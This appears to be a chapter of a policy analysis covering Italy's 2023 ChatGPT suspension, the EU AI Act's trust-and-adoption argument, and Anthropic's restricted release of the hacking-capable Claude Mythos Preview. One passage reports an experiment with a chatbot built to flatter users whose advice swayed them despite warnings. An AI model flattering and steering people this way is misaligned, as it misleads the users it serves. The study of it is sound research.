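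The Garante's president issued the order alone, as an urgent measure, and the full panel ratified it nine days later. Formally, it only limited data processing, but a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so in practice it was a ban. It did little for Italians who didn't use ChatGPT, because someone in Paris could still ask the same model about them. Any benefit to them had to come mostly from changes to the product.

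### What OpenAI changed

On 3 April, the first working day after the block, OpenAI told the Garante that it was willing to meet, and the two sides held a video call two days later. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). It would lift the ban once OpenAI met the first seven, due by 30 April. The other two were a plan for proper age checks, due on 31 May, and an information campaign in the Italian media, due on 15 May.

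OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met all seven. It had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training and linked to it from the home, log-in and registration pages. European users could fill in a form to object to the use of their data or ask OpenAI to delete it, and users could keep their conversations out of training. New users had to give a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent agreed. OpenAI also changed its legal justification for training to "legitimate interest", one of the two options the Garante had offered. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that some of the new information also reached people outside Europe.

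One of the seven changes was incomplete. The Garante wanted people to be able to get false statements about themselves corrected or, if correction was technically impossible, deleted. OpenAI said it was still researching corrections and offered an email address and the deletion form.

OpenAI handled the two later conditions worse. The order required it to agree the content of the campaign with the Garante, but it gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two papers without doing so first. The authority objected strongly and was not satisfied with OpenAI's next proposal either. OpenAI did not choose a company to check ages until the end of September. It had met the conditions for restoring access in Italy two days early, but it was slow or careless with those that fell due afterwards. The campaign may simply have been harder to organise, but the contrast suggests that the threat of losing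 access was a major reason OpenAI met the earlier conditions.

### The fine and the court ruling

In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 per cent of its 2023 revenue. It was the first fine under the GDPR for generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Of the total, €9 million was for the missing legal basis, poor information and lack of age checks, and €5.68 million was for the failed campaign. The fine for not reporting the data breach to the Garante was only €320,000 because OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly and had reported it, though to a regulator with no jurisdiction.

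OpenAI argued that it was a small research organisation that had never planned to run a major consumer service, and that it had improved its practices as ChatGPT grew. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it starts processing data, not after its product succeeds. It added that the violations had given OpenAI a competitive advantage, but it reduced the fine to reflect changes OpenAI had made since the ban.

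A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main EU office in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024. The court disagreed and held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland. It did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, and ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the same allegations.

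The ruling does not undermine the 2023 suspension, because OpenAI had no recognised EU base at the time, so any national regulator could act. But it weakens fines as a deterrent, since a company under investigation can change its regulator by setting up an office elsewhere. As with Cruise, losing access to customers mattered more than the fine. The suspension led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within four weeks, but the company has yet to pay anything after three years of proceedings.

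### What programmers lost

Three studies of the ban use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group. If the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference between their changes is the effect of the event.

The best-known figure, that Italian programmers' output fell by half, comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). Kreitmeir and Raschky tracked about 8,200 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of programs that others can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day was about 2.4 per cent, and the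 ban cut it by 1.2 percentage points.

This result is fragile. Fewer than 1,000 of the Italians listed an organisation, so the estimate amounts to about 23 fewer releases over two days. The margin of error runs from a fall of roughly 10 per cent to a fall of 90 per cent. There was no clear change in the broader measures of activity or among users who listed no organisation. The effect had disappeared by the third working day.

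A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, and compared the four working days after the ban with the same days a week earlier. They treated users with accounts opened before 2017 as experienced and those with newer accounts as less experienced.

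| Change during the ban | All users | Less experienced | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of producing code on a given day | No clear change | +8% | No clear change |
| Rate at which projects accepted proposed code | No clear change | +46% | No clear change |
| Chance of resolving a reported problem | −32% | No clear change | −39% |

Less experienced programmers seem to have done more and better work without ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners could not spot its mistakes. They cite a test in which 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. ChatGPT may instead have distracted people, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

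Kreitmeir and Raschky tested many outcomes, so some effects could have appeared by chance. After they corrected for this, only the 46 per cent rise remained clearly significant, and it started from a very low base. Account age is a crude measure of experience, since an experienced user can open a new account. Still, the pattern did not appear when they pretended the ban had begun a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022.

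The later paper is more reliable than the first and does not support a large overall loss, but it covers only four days. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses a more demanding design, following programmers in Italy, France and Portugal week by week until after the ban ended. The weeks after the ban matter because an effect caused by losing ChatGPT should reverse when access returns.

### What companies and investors lost

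*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies with those of 228 companies from Britain and the rest of the EU, matched by industry, size and profitability. Over the four weeks of the suspension, Italian companies in the industries where ChatGPT could do most of the work, such as information and professional services, did about 9 per cent worse than the comparison predicted. Small companies did 7.1 per cent worse than large ones, and young companies 6.8 per cent worse than old ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction.

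The 9 per cent loss is too large to be explained by a month without a chatbot, because a share price reflects many years of expected profits. Investors must have feared lasting restrictions or reacted to something else. The exposed companies' share prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues attribute to continuing doubts about regulation. If they are right, the loss reflects fear of the regulator more than the value of ChatGPT. Some of these companies also sold AI. Shares in Expert.ai, an Italian firm that had just launched a product using the same type of model as OpenAI's, fell about 8 per cent on the day of the announcement.

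Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing, because analysts in Italy and abroad often cover the same company. Whatever happened to the company affected both groups, but only those in Italy lost access to ChatGPT. The sample had 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy, covering 112 Italian companies. During the ban, the analysts in Italy became 10.9 per cent less likely, relative to those abroad, to issue a forecast for a company in a given month.

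In the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) also used AI-detection software on the analysts' reports. Analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban, and the effects were stronger among those whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted. Forecasts also became less accurate. The gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares widened, a sign that traders were less sure what the shares were worth. In the earlier version, the gap widened less for companies with more foreign investors, who still had ChatGPT. The abstract of the published paper does not mention the 9 per cent fall in share prices.

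### Getting round the ban

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's location by routing the connection through another country, and websites soon published instructions for using one to reach ChatGPT. To estimate the effect, Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from the rest of the EU to model what would have happened in Italy without the ban. On the first working day, Google's 100-point index of search interest in VPNs was 52 points higher in Italy than the model predicted, and it averaged 21 points higher over the week.

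People who search for a VPN may not use one, so the researchers also looked at Tor, a free network that conceals where a connection comes from. The number of Italians using its unlisted entry points, which websites find harder to block, rose by about 9 per cent over the week, while use of the ordinary entry points hardly changed. Nobody counted how many of the 1.8 million users got back to ChatGPT, or how they did it.

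Switching to a rival was harder. Bertomeu and colleagues report that Google's Bard did not reach Europe until July, although Kreitmeir and Raschky list it among the alternatives still open to Italians. GitHub's coding assistant, which used OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout the suspension.

The ban prevented almost no harm to people who bypassed it. OpenAI still received their conversations but could no longer tell that they were in Italy, so any protection reserved for Italian users would not have applied to them.

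Employees often could not use a VPN to get around the block, because many companies forbid VPNs on their networks. This may be why the early fall in releases appeared only among programmers who listed an organisation, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Small and young companies may have suffered because ChatGPT gave them abilities that larger rivals already had in-house, and they had less to fall back on without it.

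### Weighing the suspension

None of these studies measures the privacy harm the ban prevented, so they cannot show whether the ban was worthwhile. They also concern the ChatGPT of 2023, which about 3 per cent of Italians used each month. Far more people depended on AI at work by June 2026, when a US order took Claude Fable 5 offline. Models are also much better at programming now, so beginners who lost access to one would probably produce less, not more.

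It is also hard to know how much of the change to ChatGPT the ban caused. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, French, Spanish and German regulators announced their own investigations that April, and European regulators set up a joint task force. OpenAI would probably have had to make similar changes eventually, but the ban made it act within weeks.

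Bertomeu thought the Garante had acted recklessly. In *A cautionary tale* (Savat 2023), he complains that it consulted neither the people affected nor elected officials, and he argues that regulators should always weigh costs and benefits first. That asks too much of an authority enforcing a legal right, because people do not lose a right when others find it expensive. But the Garante could have protected the same right with less disruption by setting its nine conditions on 30 March and threatening a ban if OpenAI missed a deadline. OpenAI would have faced the same potential loss, and companies would have had time to prepare.

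Skipping the warning makes sense when each extra day does serious, irreversible harm. Here, OpenAI had already fixed the bug and collected the training data. The best argument for urgency was that children were using ChatGPT without any age check, but even after the ban a child could get in by entering a false date of birth.

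## The EU AI Act and the claim that trust raises adoption

The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act in 2024, the year after Italy suspended ChatGPT. The Act sets rules for companies that develop AI systems and for organisations that use them. It aims to protect people's health, safety and rights, and to get Europeans to use more AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official web guide to the law, gives both aims, saying that Europeans can trust what AI offers and that the EU's measures will strengthen the uptake of AI.

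Supporters of the Act often argue that rules make AI products safer, that people come to trust the safer products, and that this trust leads them to use AI more. If they are right, the added use makes up for some of the benefit Europeans lose when the rules delay products or keep them off the market. If they are wrong, Europeans lose that benefit with no increase in use to offset it.

### What the Act requires

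The Act sorts AI systems by how much harm their use could do.

| Level of risk | Examples | Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions at work | Ban | February 2025 |
| High | Software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers, AI in robot-assisted surgery | Testing, records, human supervision and other duties | December 2027 or August 2028 |
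| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | August 2026 |
| Minimal | Most other systems | None | – |

The newest bans took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, have had separate duties since August 2025, including publishing a summary of their training material.

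The trust argument rests mainly on the duties for high-risk systems. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to find and reduce the software's risks, check that its training data are suitable, keep technical records and let a person overrule it. The company must then confirm that the software meets these requirements and give it a CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the company does this assessment without an outside inspector.

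### Do the rules make products safer?

Nobody can measure this yet for high-risk systems, because the Act's duties for them don't start until December 2027. OpenAI altered ChatGPT within four weeks of Italy's order, which shows that a regulator can change an AI product quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the product became safer.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on rules that make hidden quality visible in other markets. When cities gave restaurants prominent hygiene grades, kitchens got cleaner and customers moved to the better ones. Public ratings of hospitals and doctors also changed behaviour, but some providers improved their scores by choosing which patients to treat. So a rule can improve both safety and demand when outsiders measure what matters, but companies will look for ways to raise their scores that are easier than improving quality.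 A company that assesses its own software can do this more easily than a restaurant that an inspector visits.

### Do rules make people trust AI?

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent survey, by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, which helped to pay for it. The survey covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with samples matched to each country's adults by age, gender and region. Fifty-four per cent of respondents were wary of trusting AI, 70 per cent thought it needed regulation, and only 43 per cent thought existing laws were adequate.

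Gillespie and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which several beliefs predict trust, and trust predicts acceptance. Belief in institutions was by far the strongest predictor of trust, with a standardised coefficient of 0.62, followed by expected benefits (0.23), knowledge of AI (0.11) and worry about risks (−0.08). People who thought the safeguards were good trusted AI far more, as we would expect if the EU's claim were true.

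The coefficient probably overstates the effect of law. The institutional measure combines the belief that the rules are sufficient with confidence that companies and governments will use AI in the public interest. That confidence is already close to trust in AI, so a correlation between the measure and trust is unsurprising. The model also predicts whether people approve of AI in society, not whether they use it.

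A more serious problem is that 83 per cent of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic, where the AI Act was already in force, only 5 per cent knew of one, and a law cannot reassure people who have never heard of it. Some people may already assume that someone has checked the AI they use. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) notes earlier findings that people often presume safeguards that do not exist. A good law would give these people better grounds for their trust without increasing it.

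### Does trust lead people to use AI?

Two-thirds of the people in the Melbourne survey used AI regularly, although more than half were wary of it. Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. By 2024, the share of employees there who used AI at work had risen from 54 to 67 per cent, even though trust had fallen in most of the countries and worry had grown. Distrust did not stop this increase, but it may still have held use below what it could have been, because the two surveys questioned different people and AI became far more useful in between.

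Within a single year, people who trust AI more also use it more. Among employees, the correlation between trusting AI at work and using it often was 0.46, so each accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. This fits the EU's claim, but it fits two other explanations equally well. People may come to trust AI by using it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies from several countries, finds that familiarity with AI consistently goes with trust, and people who have ridden in robotaxis are likewise more comfortable with them. Alternatively, a third factor may raise both trust and use. People who are young, well paid or trained in AI trust and use it more, and a law would not change anyone's age or income.

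Gillespie and colleagues asked the roughly 27 per cent of employees who never used AI at work why they did not. The most common reason, given by 58 per cent, was that AI was not helpful, required or used in their job. Only 12 per cent mentioned distrust, slightly fewer than said their employer did not allow AI. A law that removed all distrust would therefore lead at most about 3 per cent of all employees to start using AI at work. In the United States, Sweden, the Netherlands and a few other rich countries, 15 to 20 per cent of non-users mentioned distrust, and the gain there might be twice as large. A law might also lead cautious users to rely on AI for more of their work, which these figures do not measure.

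Norway is a better example for the EU's side. It applies the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, although it is not an EU member. Among the rich countries in the survey, its people were the most likely to know of a law on AI (32 per cent), and they were unusually willing to trust and use AI. But most Norwegians have confidence in their government anyway, which may explain all three.

### What happens when researchers add a label

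*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments testing whether a trust label makes people more willing to use an AI system. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to choose whom to interview. Some saw a label saying that experts had certified the system as trustworthy, and others saw no label. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the label raised stated intention to use such systems by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 232, a plain label raised it by 2.2 points and one that listed the certifier's criteria raised it by 2.5.

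Those two samples came from social media and had an average age of 28. The third experiment used 846 people chosen to resemble the British population, and the effect shrank to roughly half a point. Even that may overstate the effect, because participants in the comparison group learned that some AI systems had a label and that this one did not, which gave them a reason for suspicion that ordinary customers lack. De Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less, so part of a label's effect may be to move users between products.

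Pfeuffer tested a traffic-light label with several grades on fictional smart fridges and voice assistants. Her 100 participants trusted the better-graded products more, were more willing to use them and thought them worth more money. They judged unlabelled products about the same as those with a middling grade. A graded label therefore lowers demand for poor products as well as raising demand for good ones.

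People also respond to the law that governs a product. Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, described an imaginary email assistant to 1,734 Americans and Europeans and varied where it stored their data. Participants were 8 to 11 percentage points more willing to use it with servers in the EU than with servers in Hong Kong. This is the most direct support for the EU's claim, although the gap between the EU and the United States was only 4 or 5 points. Hong Kong may also have put people off for political reasons that had little to do with data protection law.

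Other experiments found almost no effect. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people how much of an imaginary inheritance they would let an automated adviser invest. Some were told that an agency had certified the adviser, and others that it had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that it would respect their preferences for every possible input. Such a proof is a far stronger guarantee than any test, which covers only the cases somebody tries. Neither guarantee noticeably changed trust. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hearing afterwards that the investment had succeeded or failed changed opinions much more. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had a similar result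 with 478 people. Calling a car's AI "trustworthy" made it seem easier to use and more benevolent, but did not change how people judged it in particular situations.

Tausch and colleagues mention that the results may be mixed because a label helps only while people's trust is below some threshold. Job applicants have good reason to distrust software that might reject them, so a label has more room to raise trust in hiring software than in a bank's website.

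Honest information can also put people off. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI, much like the one the Act now requires, made no measurable difference. Warnings about the flattery slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their desire to return, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but its advice influenced them almost as much as it did without the warnings.

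Almost all of these experiments asked people what they would do with hypothetical products. They show that a visible, simple and credible signal can make people more willing to use AI, though the effect is modest among ordinary people. The CE mark might provide such a signal, but a law that works only through technical documents would not.

### Products that Europeans got late

The benefits of trust are uncertain, but some drawbacks of European regulation are easy to see. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back its new AI features from the EU because of "regulatory uncertainties" (DW, *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe*, 2024). American iPhone users got them that October and Europeans in April 2025 (The Next Web, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that makes the largest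 technology companies open their products to rivals. Apple (2025) gave the same reason for delaying Live Translation, which translates conversations through its earphones. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple asked the EU to repeal the law and the Commission refused.

The dispute grew in June 2026, when Apple withheld its new assistant, Siri AI, from European iPhones and iPads and gave no release date. Apple said the EU wanted it to give any company's assistant direct access to users' private data. It had offered to build an intermediary that would give other assistants safe access, and to launch Siri AI while it phased this in over 18 months. The Commission's spokesman replied that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*. He said Apple had asked for an exemption that would have given Siri an unfair advantage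 over other AI assistants, as Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026) reported.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which side is right, and Apple benefits when European customers blame Brussels. But the AI Act is an unlikely cause, because Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs, where the AI Act and the GDPR apply just as they do on phones. The DMA's duties cover the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not the Mac's.

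Privacy law, rather than the AI Act, delayed Google's and Meta's AI assistants in the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, about four months after the United States, because Ireland's privacy regulator had questions about it. Meta postponed its assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the same regulator asked it not to train its models on Europeans' public posts, and released it there in March 2025. The AI Act therefore gets blamed for delays that other laws caused. This only partly defends the Act, since its most demanding duties have not started yet and a delay affects European users the same way whichever law causes it.

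### Products that never appeared

Products that never launch are harder to observe than products that launch late. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure these losses by following 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, a period that includes the start of the GDPR in May 2018. It estimates that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the market, and it finds that the number of new apps halved. Using a model of which apps people choose and when developers find it worth launching one, it predicts that in the long run the GDPR cuts both the use of apps and the benefit to users by about a third.

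This is the strongest evidence against the idea that protection raises adoption. If the GDPR made people trust apps more, the gain fell far short of making up for the apps that disappeared. But like Peltzman's count of new drugs, the estimate relies heavily on comparing the years before and after a law, so some of the measured loss may come from other changes in the app store. It also puts no value on privacy, and some of the apps that left may have misused data. Still, part of the loss comes from apps that nobody launched, and nobody can know in advance which of those would have become popular.

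Official figures on AI use in the EU and the US are not directly comparable, so they cannot settle the argument over trust and adoption. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The US Census Bureau's figure was about 10 per cent in the autumn of 2025, but it included companies with a single employee, which use AI less, and covered only the previous two weeks. It also counted only AI used to produce goods or services. When the bureau began asking about any business function, late that year, its figure jumped to about 17 per cent. Even if the surveys matched, differences between their results would reflect company size, industry and investment as well as regulation.

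### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and the change took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Garrigues. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

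The official reason for the delay was that companies had no agreed way to comply. The Act relies on technical standards, and companies that follow them are presumed to meet the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, which also reported that large technology companies had lobbied for easier rules. Supporters in the Council also wanted to remove duplication for products that other EU safety laws already cover, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under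 Omnibus VII* describes.

Critics object to the delay for different reasons. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the high-risk duties demand too much, and that the Omnibus postpones them without easing them. The opposite complaint is that people whom software unfairly rejects for a job or a loan must wait another 16 months for protection. Some may wait much longer because, as Legal 500 points out, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. A company with a doubtful product therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes.

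The EU argues that trust raises adoption, so delaying the rules meant to make AI trustworthy should also delay adoption. The delay is easier to defend if the rules could not have produced trust yet. Without standards, careful and careless companies alike would have had to guess what the law required, and buyers would have learned little from their CE marks. This defence holds only if the standards bodies use the extra time well, and the new dates will apply even if the standards are unfinished.

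### When a rule can raise adoption

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to explain how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the AI tools for reading hospital scans are good and half are bad. A good one is worth €10,000 to a hospital and costs €7,000 to make. A bad one is worth €2,000 and costs €1,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, €6,000. The makers of good tools would lose €1,000 on each sale, so they would leave the market, and hospitals would end up with bad tools or none.

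Suppose a law requires a test that costs €1,000 per tool and that only good tools can pass. Hospitals will pay up to €10,000 for a tool that passes, and its maker spends €8,000, so good tools return to the market. The safety rule therefore raises adoption, which no company could have done by praising its own product. If bad tools can also pass, hospitals will again pay only €6,000 and the makers of good tools will stay away. If hospitals could judge the tools themselves, good ones would have sold without the law, and the test would only add €1,000 to their cost.

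Erlei and colleagues tested the idea on 330 people, who earned money for correct answers. In each of 30 tasks, such as spotting a fake hotel review, they could answer themselves or hand the task to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Some participants saw an accuracy score for each system, but a third of the bad systems had good scores. When six of the ten systems were bad, one picked at random would be right 45 per cent of the time, and one picked from those with good scores 65 per cent. The researchers expected people to get about 55 per cent right on their own, so handing tasks to AI should have improved their results only if they could see the scores.

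People who saw the scores chose better systems and earned more, unless nearly all the systems were bad. But they did not use AI more often. Participants in another group had enough information to identify a good system with certainty, but still handed over only 58 per cent of the tasks, giving up about a fifth of what they could have earned. Revealing quality mainly moved people from bad systems to good ones, a benefit that would not show up in a survey that counted users.

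The trust argument is therefore strongest for products like surgical AI, because patients cannot judge them and most medical devices above low risk already need approval from an independent body. It is weaker for chatbots, whose users can see whether the answers are useful, though not what happens to their data. With hiring software, the applicant bears the risk but the employer decides whether to buy, so applicants' trust has little effect on adoption. Employers might still want proof that the software does not discriminate, because they cannot easily check this and may be sued if it does, but a mark that the seller awards itself is poor proof.

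## Claude Mythos Preview: giving a dangerous model only to selected defenders

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs from a short prompt. It held back the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University had already published their own replica in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger. In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3, the next model, on its own servers and let approved customers send it requests. Most leading American developers now offer their best models this way. A company can monitor how people use a model on its servers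 and cut off anyone who misuses it, but it cannot take back a downloaded copy.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to offer it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

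Only members of a scheme called Project Glasswing could use the model. Anthropic chose eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use it to search for flaws in their own code and in open-source software, which anyone may read, change and reuse. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source groups.

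### Why defenders should go first

Security research is dual use because an engineer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it both have to find it first. Anthropic could not simply remove the model's ability to find flaws, because defenders needed it too.

Anthropic also expected other developers to catch up soon. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the gap at 6 to 12 months and warned that some of them might release their models without protections. Once engineers have repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, attackers can't use the flaw against those users, however good their models are. So giving only defenders the model for a few months can leave everyone safer afterwards. A small group can protect many people because the same few pieces of software run on billions of machines. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it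 added in June, a major attack on just one could affect more than 100 million people.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, delay is valuable because society learns whether a technology is dangerous. Anthropic was already convinced of the danger and waited so that people could make repairs. The value of the head start therefore depends on how many repairs they make while it lasts.

### What the partners found

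Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks, reports that by 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Outsiders cannot check the total, because the partners are keeping most of the details private until users are safe.

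The evidence on open-source software is better, because outside firms checked part of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them serious. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of the serious ones. They judged 1,587 (90.6 per cent) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4 per cent) as serious.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, the people who look after each project, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still within the 90 days that the industry customarily allows before a finder publishes a flaw. Some had fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had probably missed a few fixes. Many were overloaded, some so badly that they asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

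Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, checked progress again about five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he went through the ledger in which Anthropic records the status of findings it has reported or plans to report. The ledger covered only 2,736 of Anthropic's 26,153 findings, and he counted 202 as fixed, or 0.8 per cent of all the findings.

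| All severities, open-source software | Anthropic, 22 May | Garrity, about five months in | Anthropic, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of those reported | 6% | 8% | 12% |

In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures for reports and fixes from Anthropic's website the day after the update. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) current dashboard and include flaws that other Claude models found.

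Garrity's 0.8 per cent makes the maintainers look slower than they were, because most of the 26,153 findings had never reached them, and nobody had yet checked whether most of those were real. The share of reported flaws that maintainers have fixed is a fairer measure. It doubled between May and November but is still low. Garrity's other complaints are harder to answer. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time, twice the number in its own ledger, and he could not reconcile them. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but the outside firms had also marked down many of Claude's ratings, so the headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws is probably too high.

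### How far ahead the model was

Withholding a model prevents harm only to the extent that the model adds risk beyond what is already available, so it matters whether Mythos Preview could do much that public models could not. The research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them of how well a model can exploit a known flaw, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement, was about 3 months ahead.

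The AI Security Institute, a British government laboratory, reached a similar view from its own tests. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 8 months, and by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster estimate, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

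Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Twenty-one large organisations published 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average and 262 per cent more in May. But they had just received a large amount of free computing power for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data that other AI tools had already checked, got five reports from Mythos Preview. Only one was a security flaw, and it was minor. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) went further in a blog post that June, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, writing that the model's superiority at finding flaws was "just not true". That is stronger than the evidence allows, since Epoch AI also found that the model raised fewer false alarms, which saves defenders a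 lot of work.

If Epoch AI is right, the restriction was better targeted than its critics suggest. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and they could already do much of that with public models. Attackers also need to exploit flaws, and Mythos Preview was furthest ahead at exploitation. Withholding it therefore hindered attackers more than it hindered defenders outside the project, although defenders also use exploits to prove that a suspected flaw is real.

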